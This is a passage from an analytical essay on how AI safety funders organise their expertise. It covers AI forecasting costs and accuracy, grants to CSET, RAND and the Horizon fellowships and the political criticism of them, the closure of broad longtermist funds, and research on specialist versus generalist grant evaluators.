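| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
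| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition, open to everyone, in August 2026. Together, the two projects make it fairly clear that AI is now about as good as strong human forecasters on ordinary questions.

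AI forecasting is also much cheaper. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests by Metaculus, the makers of the top 15 bots in a fall 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasts on 1,000 questions would cost a funder $1,400, less than a human team costs for one question.

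### What cheap forecasts leave to people

A grantmaker usually wants to know what a grant would change. This requires a conditional forecast, such as the chance that a company will adopt a safeguard if a research group gets $2 million, compared with the chance if it doesn't. In the institute's tests about a year ago, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

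Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If companies that adopt a safeguard have fewer accidents because they were already more careful, the forecast would exaggerate the safeguard's effect. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

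AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, so they are least reliable on the subject an AI funder cares about most. A funder that replaced its AI specialists with a large number of cheap AI forecasts would probably make the same mistake as the superforecasters.

AI reduces the need to pay people for forecasts on ordinary questions or to subsidize websites that collect them. Startups already sell AI forecasts, so philanthropists have less reason to fund such systems. Someone still has to choose questions whose answers could change a grant and judge whether an AI system is reliable on questions of that type. Both tasks become more important when forecasts are easy to get, and both require knowing a lot about the grants.

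### Help without a separate program

An AI grantmaker is well placed to do this. Judging a study of how a virus spreads takes years of training in biology, but someone who works on AI can learn fairly quickly how to write a clear question and score the answers. For a survey about AI progress, choosing the right questions is probably the harder part. The case for a separate team is therefore weaker in forecasting than in biosecurity.

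The closure may harm other causes more than AI safety. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay thought that forecasting work on lab-grown meat had helped donors spend millions of dollars better, by showing how hard the meat would be to produce cheaply. An AI fund has little reason to pay for a study like that, or for research on forecasting methods that would help every cause a little.

Closing the fund also gave up some option value, though probably not much. The program had two full-time staff at its launch, about the team size Karnofsky had recommended for keeping a cause open, so the closure mostly saved grant money rather than salaries. If Coefficient Giving wanted to expand its forecasting work again, it could start with the organizations that its other funds still support.

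Abramovitch expected the funder to keep making at least $5 million of forecasting grants, nearly a third of the fund's 2025 total. Another commenter thought these grants would now be more useful because each would have to compete with the other grants in its fund. In the AI fund, a forecasting project has to look better than other safety projects, so its supporters need to explain which AI decision it would help with. An AI funder that works this way needs good forecasts and one or two people who know what to ask, but not a forecasting program.

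## Policy networks in Washington

Expert advice helps a government only if somebody there uses it, so AI safety funders have also paid to place experts in and around government. In Washington, these experts include officials, congressional staff and think tank researchers. They form a *policy network*, a group of people who know each other and work on related subjects. Open Philanthropy funded much of this network. Many of the network's leading members came from national security, intelligence or biosecurity.

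### What a policy network supplies

Suppose an expert thinks AI companies should have to report their safety test results. To get the government to require this, someone has to know which law lets the president demand such reports, which agency would collect them and which officials have to agree. Officials also have to trust that person enough to share an unfinished draft.

Timing matters just as much, because the White House may write an order in a few weeks and not return to the subject for years. Congress is similar. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write a White House document on AI and civil rights, told Politico there was a sense that "we get one shot" before lawmakers lose interest (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, October 2023).

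Most knowledge of how policy is made in Washington isn't specific to AI. Someone who learned how agencies write rules from working on pandemics or cyberattacks can use that knowledge in AI policy too, so it is a likely source of complementarity.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises officials on technology and security. Open Philanthropy's AI program launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its first director, Jason Matheny, said at the time that there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", as quoted in *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*.

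There were few AI policy specialists to hire. Of the seven other founding team members Open Philanthropy described, only Helen Toner had worked mainly on AI policy, partly at Open Philanthropy itself. The others included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and two cybersecurity specialists.

Open Philanthropy made two more grants to CSET in 2021, of $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. The second appears in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the original $55 million, the grants total $101.92 million. Press reports usually give $97 million, which is the original grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021. The grant records show an increase of $46.92 million that year, so the usual total seems to be about $5 million too low. When it announced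 the increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports.

CSET's best-documented effect on AI policy came through former staff. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and hired Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the hiring records. It also cites a Semafor report that called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the administration's restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China.

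This is good evidence that CSET supplied someone who shaped an important policy, but weaker evidence that CSET or its funder caused the policy. Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity and international relations before CSET existed, and the White House might have hired him from another institution. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

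Hiring records show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work in the White House. Open Philanthropy was also not the only donor to the program he had led at CSET. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for the program in 2019.

It is also unclear whether the chip restrictions made AI safer, so an AI safety funder can't count them as a success just because people it supported helped to write them. Part of Open Philanthropy's case for CSET was that American officials focused too much on technological superiority, which could lead to accidents or an arms race. The restrictions were meant to keep the United States ahead of China. They may give American companies more time to be careful, or they may make the race more hostile.

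### Expertise that moves with a person

Matheny's career shows how one person can carry expertise between causes. He worked in global health and biosecurity before joining IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. There he ran the forecasting tournament in which Philip Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, then led CSET. After just over a year in the White House, he became head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, in 2022.

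Open Philanthropy wanted Matheny to run CSET partly because of his "strong government experience and national security qualifications". It had checked his reputation in confidential conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policy. But the government had paid for most of that experience, and an AI funder with no other programs could also have backed him in 2019. His career shows that knowledge from other fields can help AI policy, but not that an AI funder should run programs in those fields.

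Depending so much on one person is risky. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left after about two years. Open Philanthropy still added the $38.92 million five months later, so it presumably decided that CSET could manage without him. After he moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy began making gifts there for him to spend at his discretion.

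CSET also tried putting forecasting inside a policy institute. In 2020 it launched Foretell, a website where volunteers predicted measurable events in technology and security. Its staff broke broad questions, such as whether tension between the United States and China was growing, into several smaller ones with clear answers. They combined the forecasts to see which way events were heading. The project moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 under the name INFER, and later to RAND.

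This arrangement addresses one complaint in the dispute over forecasting's value, that forecasters seldom know what decision-makers need. Policy researchers who talk to officials every week should ask more useful questions than those on a general forecasting website. However, public examples of a Foretell forecast changing an AI policy are hard to find, and there is little evidence of how much the forecasting and policy expertise benefited from each other.

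### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. It grew out of a program described in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, which placed people in full-time jobs "related to AI or biosecurity policy". Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 group.

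The grants went to individual fellows and some of their host organizations, and the total also covered other costs, though reporters have described it as seed money for Horizon. A spokesperson for the funder told Politico that Horizon had started the program as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, a role it held until it could become a separate organization. Good Ventures then gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

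Horizon deliberately combines AI safety and biosecurity. Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. One fellow, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that controls exports, and studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. There is no sign that his research changed a rule. Training people together evidently doesn't guarantee that they will work on both subjects. Another fellow worked on biosecurity for Senator Todd Young, whose spokesperson said the fellow had little to do with AI policy.

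Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship went on to work in policy or public service. Founders Pledge is promoting Horizon to donors, and the figure doesn't measure what the fellows achieved. But it suggests that a grant for a one-year placement can bring someone into the network for much longer than a year.

A fellow's influence is hard to trace because congressional staff seldom get public credit. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office in August 2025, when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

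### RAND and Biden's order on AI

RAND is much older and larger than CSET, and gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Open Philanthropy had once paid it $103,000 for a report on legalizing marijuana in Vermont. Larger gifts began after Matheny took over. The AI program made these, according to the grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
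|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| About July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, a graduate school and a center on China |

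These come to $32 million. The biosecurity program gave another $14 million, on Andrew Snyder-Beattie's recommendation according to Open Philanthropy. Politico reported a $10 million biosecurity gift in May 2023, probably the same one before the funder increased it. If so, two of the funder's teams gave money to the same person at the same institution within about a month. The teams may well have shared what they knew about him, but each could also have decided independently.

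RAND's researchers brought AI and biosecurity together. In September 2023 one of them, Jeff Alstott, told a Senate panel about extreme risks from AI, particularly those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A biological attack is easier to imagine than most other disasters people fear from AI, so biosecurity knowledge may have helped make the general case for regulation.

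President Biden signed his executive order on AI six weeks later. Its fourth section required companies developing powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and also led to the 2024 rules on DNA synthesis screening.

There are several pieces of evidence that RAND influenced the order:

- At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analysis had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.
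- RAND later confirmed that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.
- Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the fourth section.
- A letter from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), notes that the order included all six of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony.

The first two pieces of evidence are the most convincing because they come from RAND. Together with Politico's reporting, they make it close to certain that RAND contributed to the order. The match with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence, because other people were making similar proposals and Alstott may have recommended some things because he knew the White House was already considering them. The leading AI companies had promised the White House in July to test their models for dangerous abilities, so the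 order would probably have included some version of the testing provisions even without RAND.

The order is even harder to trace to Open Philanthropy's money. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House and would have had contacts there anyway. The April gift may have paid for some of the research or allowed RAND to do it sooner. RAND's spokesperson said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

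RAND's influence also had limits. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a plan for the government to license companies working on advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, but Congress never passed it. President Trump revoked the executive order, the network's most visible success, on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. DNA synthesis screening survived because the new administration wanted its own version.

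### The criticism in 2023

A Politico investigation reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people they lend to the government. Fellows worked for three of the senators closest to the talks on AI legislation. Some critics thought the arrangement was improper, while others were more worried about the ideas the fellows might bring.

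Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to be "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but it had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the program officer who recommended many of its AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board. In 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though he stepped down that December.

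David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought paying fellows through Horizon could hide where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure. This seems the fairest criticism, because it applies even if every fellow was honest and did good work. Senators can allow for a fellow's possible bias only if they know who is paying.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Venkatasubramanian worried that talk of distant catastrophes would draw attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. The funder's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Many experts disagreed. However, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June,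 which makes it less likely that the network was promoting licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

The institutions also defended themselves. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program had no policy goals and did not choose the offices where fellows worked. CSET said it had complete control over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on present harms. Levine said many of the funder's AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophes, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his foundation.

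Zwetsloot and Levine both said that nobody screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Yet Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that applicants did not need any particular worldview, so it does not prove that fellows were screened. But people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to hear about the program and apply.

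RAND's disclosure policy has a similar weakness. In a note attached to Matheny's testimony to a House committee, RAND promises to disclose who funds its published research, but Alstott's licensing plan wasn't published research. He told its recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the plan was not final. Still, a disclosure rule that covers only finished reports misses much of a policy network's work, since drafts and private conversations are often more influential.

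### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Many critics in 2023 thought the network distracted Washington from regulating AI properly. Later attacks came mostly from conservatives who accused it of wanting too much regulation.

In a September 2024 letter, Cruz argued that RAND had helped the government censor social media and was now doing the same for AI. He wrote that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, which matches the grant records ($5.5 million plus $10.5 million). He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic.

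The Examiner published its article on Horizon in late 2025 and its article on Matheny and Buchanan in April 2026. In September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made a similar charge against organizations that warn about AI. Days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups to what it calls the censorship industry, and named RAND and the evaluation group METR.

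The Trump administration joined the campaign against effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to push the military into submission. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, see the campaign as a way to discredit worry about AI before that worry leads to laws. They doubt the campaign is working, because public worry seems to have grown since it began. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

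Horizon again replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of views. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, so it is hard to describe as partisan. Some of its fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and against predictions of an AI apocalypse.

AI companies, executives and investors also put money into this debate, giving over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon described here total about $163 million over more than six years. The two sums paid for different things, and industry donors did not all want the same policies. But if philanthropists stopped paying for AI experts in Washington, officials would probably get more of their advice from companies.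 Zwetsloot gives this as a reason for the government to hire its own experts, and says he hopes programs like Horizon will one day be unnecessary.

### Whether distrust spreads between causes

Programs funded by the same donor share its reputation, so a scandal in one can hurt another. The formula for complements should include this harm. In the earlier example, the biosecurity program did 8 units of good alone and added 5 to the AI work. If there is a 25% chance that anger over AI policy halves the biosecurity program's results, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit, which reduces the benefit of having both programs from 5 to 4. The harm to the AI program itself doesn't count, because it would have happened even without the biosecurity program.

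Distrust that spreads from biosecurity to AI could do more harm, because the AI program in the example does 100 units of good. A 10% chance of a biosecurity scandal that halved the AI program's results would cancel the entire 5 units.

There is some evidence that distrust spreads. Politico treated RAND's biosecurity money and Senator Young's biosecurity fellow as parts of an AI influence network. Cruz used RAND's work on misinformation to attack its work on AI. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that in December 2023 members and staff of the House Science Committee worried about the National Institute of Standards and Technology's plans to work with RAND on AI safety, partly because of RAND's link to Open Philanthropy. The institute said that it had made no decision and that its work was scientifically independent.

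So far, the damage to biosecurity looks small. The Trump administration published its strict DNA screening policy less than two months after its officials were denouncing effective altruism, even though Open Philanthropy had long funded work on such screening. Some damage would be hard to see, because an office that turned down a biosecurity fellow over the articles about AI would not announce it.

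A funder can't avoid this damage to its reputation by keeping its teams apart, because critics mostly look at who paid, not which program officer made the grant. The teams would still share a bad reputation, and they would lose the chance to share expertise. Separate funders would help more. Sentinel Bio can support DNA screening without having to answer for shares in an AI company, although it might know less about AI.

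### Whether AI policy still needs people from other fields

In 2019 CSET had to hire from intelligence, law and cybersecurity because so few people worked on AI policy. The field is much larger now. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new AI think tanks had opened in the city by October 2023. GovAI, the AI governance research center, ran a summer fellowship there in 2026. An AI funder can now train people in AI policy directly rather than wait for them to move over from biosecurity.

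Congress still has very few AI specialists. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that apparently no House member had a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. In other offices, the staffer who handles AI also handles several other subjects, and most technical knowledge comes from committee staff.

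AI policy has enough specialists to staff think tanks, but too few in the congressional offices that write laws. Biosecurity experts are not an obvious solution to that shortage. Moran was looking for someone with experience in AI, policy research or national security. On most AI questions, such as what companies should report after an accident, a biologist has no advantage over anyone else who understands how Congress works.

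Biologists are still needed where AI and biology overlap, for instance to decide which biological tests a company must run before releasing a model. A committee could ask a think tank for that help. The case for hiring people from other fields is stronger for senior jobs, because earning the trust of intelligence agencies and the White House takes many years. Most people who have specialized in AI policy since ChatGPT came out haven't had time to build a career like Matheny's.

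## A general long-term fund replaced by an AI fund

A funder that can't hire experienced people full-time can ask them to work part-time. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on grantmakers who spent most of the week running organizations, doing research or working on policy. EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), closed the fund in August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

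The old fund was longtermist, meaning it supported projects that might benefit people far in the future. These could include work on pandemics and nuclear war, but in its last few years the fund mostly supported work on AI risk. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000 each.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
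| Remit | The long-term future, in practice mostly AI risk | AI risk and other effects of very powerful AI |
| Pandemics and nuclear weapons | Within the remit | Only where they overlap with AI |
| Grantmakers | Largely part-time, with other jobs in the field | A full-time head and, once hired, a full-time program officer |

### Why the managers closed it

Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, evidently wrote the announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and speaks only for himself in it. The fund closed partly because AI safety had many more funders than in 2017. Other grantmakers now run large programs for technical research, policy, fieldbuilding and people changing careers.

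The managers also had other work that often seemed more valuable to them. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had recently started Lightcone Commons, the platform where funders defer to outside evaluators.

The third reason was that many of the grants that most excited Parikh created legal and reputational risks for CEA, because they were for individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy. Over time, he began to choose grants according to what CEA could easily handle. He thinks CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

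None of this implies that broad funds work badly. The arrival of other AI funders could even have been a reason for a general fund to move money back to other causes. Legal friction affects a narrow AI fund just as much, and the new fund can still make the same unusual grants while CEA tries to improve its processes.

Parikh wanted a new name so that donors would judge the new team on its own results, because he thinks the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. The name change, too, had little to do with scope.

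EA Funds says it leaves out most work on pandemics and nuclear weapons because it sees fewer opportunities there and has "limited in-house expertise". With this narrower remit, the team doesn't have to judge vaccines, but it would still have to judge a study of how AI helps people make viruses. Since the fund expects few grants above $300,000, a few hours of paid advice on each such application would probably be enough.

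### Grantmakers with other jobs

Parikh thinks AI safety funding needs people who notice overlooked ideas and act on them more than it needs evaluators' time. In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. They seldom know an area deeply enough to back an unpopular idea with conviction, and their past commitments make it hard to change direction. He accepts that dedicated staff are better at handling large numbers of small applications, the kind his fund mostly received.

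EA Funds chose to employ full-time staff for the new fund, following the model of its Animal Welfare Fund. It believes that fund succeeded mainly because Karolina Sarek took a full-time role there and hired a strong team. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new AI fund, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. He hopes a full-time team will give applicants quick and reliable answers, since people who wait too long for funding may take a safer job.

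A funder can also get expertise from other fields through part-time grantmakers. A biologist who works for an AI fund one day a week costs far less than a biosecurity program and would see enough applications to notice problems nobody had asked about. However, the fund gets only the expertise of the people who agree to join, and they may leave for better opportunities, as these managers did.

They are also likely to know the applicants. A commenter on the announcement warned that some of the old fund's remaining money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. Lightcone had waived its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but the waiver does not stop an evaluator from favoring a friend.

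The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed. A quarter went to the new fund. The managers kept control of the rest, to spend on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone's first funding round. Lightcone expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in that round, with Dustin Moskovitz among the donors. Moskovitz is the main donor to Coefficient Giving, which has far more AI grantmakers than most funders, but he also lets people outside it decide how to spend some of his money.

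It is unclear whether the part-time model would work for a large funder. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away roughly $4 million a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI program is on track to commit about 250 times that in 2026.

### A second broad fund closes

Longview Philanthropy also closed a broad fund in 2026. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* had collected money from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022 and granted over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview said that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that its strength is advising large donors.

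That explanation counts a little against broad funds, since following three fields takes more work than following one. But $3.5 million over four years is a small amount to spread over so much work, and a public fund for AI alone might have been just as distracting for Longview. Coefficient Giving closed a narrow forecasting fund in the same year, and Founders Pledge still has a fund for all global catastrophic risks.

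Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had relied on the two closed funds to allocate its own fund for catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organization approached eight possible replacements to evaluate, and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready. That fund covers a single cause. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the money it receives from October 2026 until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

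It decided that its 2023 evaluation of the old fund was not enough reason to trust the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has a different team and scope. Like Parikh, it treats a fund's expertise as belonging largely to the people who work there.

### AI work inside a global health program

A funder can also put AI work inside a program for another cause. In June 2026, Deena Mousa, a program officer on Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing side, announced a call for proposals on how work in that area should respond to AI. The call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, offers $10 million to $30 million, about 1% to 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI program this year.

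The call covers large, sudden changes that fall short of catastrophe, especially those affecting people in poor countries, and explicitly leaves catastrophic risks to the AI fund. One such change might be AI designing new drugs much faster than clinics can test them or regulators can approve them. AI might also take over the call-center and software work that some poor countries count on for growth, leaving their governments with less tax revenue.

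One suggested project would study how countries with weak tax offices could raise money as wages shrink. Another would help a government redesign its cash payments to the poor. Someone who knows public finance in poor countries would be the best judge of either proposal. That person needs only a rough idea of what AI might do, and can get it from an AI specialist or a forecast. Coefficient Giving invites applicants who have never worked on questions about the future of AI.

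The program whose expertise is harder to borrow should probably run a mixed project, with advice from the other program. By that rule, a study of drug approval in Kenya belongs with global health, while a method for removing dangerous biology from a model's training data probably belongs with AI, as long as a biologist decides what to remove.

The call might show complementarity, but mostly in how AI work helps global health. One suggested study would examine how AI should change the funder's estimates of which health programs do the most good. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, funding early research might do less good and funding clinical trials might do more. The study could improve how Coefficient Giving spends its much larger global health budget, but it would not make an AI system safer.

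### More money than people to judge it

Nan Ransohoff's essay "The third wave of American philanthropy" estimates that people who have become rich from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending across all causes, not just AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar projection by Berger, of Coefficient Giving, of about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

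Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* quotes part of the arithmetic behind Ransohoff's lower figure. Anthropic's founders own roughly 13% of the company, then worth $900 billion, and have pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion. Its employees might give another $60 billion. Other donors bring the total to $370 billion, and spending 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion.

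The 10% is the weakest part of the estimate. In a discussion of the essay, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant pointed out that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier campaigns to make them give more. At 1.5%, $370 billion would produce about $5.6 billion a year. That figure is probably too low, because much of this money is already pledged, and some may sit in accounts that can only pay out to charities.

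Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. A 5% share would be about $280 million a year at the lower rate and $1.85 billion at the higher one. The larger sum would pay for more than 43,000 grants of the size the Long-Term Future Fund used to make. Divided among the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers Hazell counted, it would give each an extra $31 million to $62 million a year to distribute.

Funders disagree about what will run short first. Parikh thinks it will be the ability to spot neglected ideas. EA Funds thinks it will be organizations that can hire people and run projects, so it wants to make many small grants to founders now. Coefficient Giving asks whether there will be enough concrete plans and leaders to carry them out. In global health, it is inviting people to set up new funds, each with a general manager responsible for progress on one problem. That would shift some judgment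 to people outside its staff.

A general foundation can bring experience from its other work. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has announced $100 million for emerging technology and security, after starting with $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions such as Stanford's Hoover Institution. New funders like this make AI safety a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving's programs in other causes, because an AI project that needs a security specialist's support has more funders to approach.

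The new money changes the earlier example of an AI funder whose biosecurity program did 8 units of good with money that would have done 10 elsewhere. If so much money arrives that the same sum would do only 6 units elsewhere, the program is worth keeping for its own results. But any of its staff who could judge AI grants well would now have much more money to direct, so each month they spend on pandemics is a bigger loss to AI safety. A biologist's occasional advice on an AI grant also becomes more valuable, because the grants are larger.

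### Specialist and generalist investors

Researchers have studied whether specialists make better choices in some other professions. Venture capitalists, like grantmakers, back young organizations with little track record. *Specialization and Success* (Gompers, Kovner and Lerner, 2009) compared venture capital firms by how specialized the firms and their individual investors were.

Firms did better when their individual investors were specialists. If the investors were already highly specialized, making the whole firm more specialized added much less. Generalists divided their money badly between industries and picked worse companies within each industry. The first is a little surprising, since one might expect a generalist to be good at comparing industries.

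For a funder with several programs, this suggests that having both an AI team and a biosecurity team does little harm as long as each grantmaker sticks to one subject. Asking one person to cover both would be riskier. But the study does not suggest that breadth helps. If investors in medicine often gave useful advice to colleagues who invested in software, broad firms should have an advantage over narrow ones, and Gompers and colleagues found no such advantage.

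This evidence is correlational, so specialization may not be the cause. *Specialization and Competition in the Venture Capital Industry* (2015) notes that Gompers and colleagues did not model why investors specialize. Good investors may get to choose their industry while weaker ones take whatever deals they can find. Investors also learn within several years whether a company has succeeded. A specialist in preventing catastrophes gets much less feedback, so extra years in one subject may not improve their judgment as much.

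In another study of venture capital, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues examined how firms responded when stock prices signaled good opportunities in an industry. Firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most, and their success rate hardly fell. Firms with a lot of experience in other industries reacted less. If grantmaking is similar, general skill is not enough to expand quickly, so a funder that wants the option to expand its pandemic work should keep someone who knows about pandemics. But the less experienced firms may have been wise to hold back, or may have lacked access to the best deals.

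Access to deals matters greatly in venture capital. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, found that each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted up to an 8% higher IPO rate among its later ones. The effect faded with time. Much of the early success came from investing in the right places at the right times, and it seems to have lasted because it gave firms better access to deals, rather than because they were better at choosing them.

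This complicates Parikh's view that a fund's record mostly reflects its managers' judgment. A well-known fund also attracts good applicants, partly because of its name. The old fund's managers reduced the loss of this advantage by sharing applications with Lightcone Commons where applicants allowed it, but the new fund still has to persuade founders to think of it first.

### Reviewers who know the field too well

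Experts may judge projects in their own field better, but they may also want their field to get more money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for medical research grants. It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

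She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's subject if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. She measured a project's quality by how often other scientists later cited it, which the committee could not have known. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), committees with a close reviewer were better at predicting which projects would earn many citations.

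To separate knowledge from favoritism, an appendix to a version of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. These applicants were of similar quality. If permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, and the applicants they had cited get more grants, favoritism is a likely explanation.

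Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. If $50 million of an AI funder's yearly grants involved biology, and a biologist's advice improved them by 3%, the advice would be worth about $1.5 million a year. That is enough to pay several biologists but far too little to justify a whole biosecurity program.

The 3% probably understates what the biologists would add. NIH committees without a close reviewer still have scientists who understand the general subject, while an AI funder without a biologist may have nobody who can tell whether an experiment makes sense. But citations measure how much attention other researchers give a project, which may have little to do with whether it prevents a catastrophe.

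The findings give some support to Parikh's model of hiring people who do the work they judge. They also suggest a danger in asking biosecurity staff to choose AI projects, since the staff may favor those that involve biology. A funder could ask biosecurity staff whether a biology test for AI is well designed, and let AI grantmakers decide whether to fund it or a study of something else.

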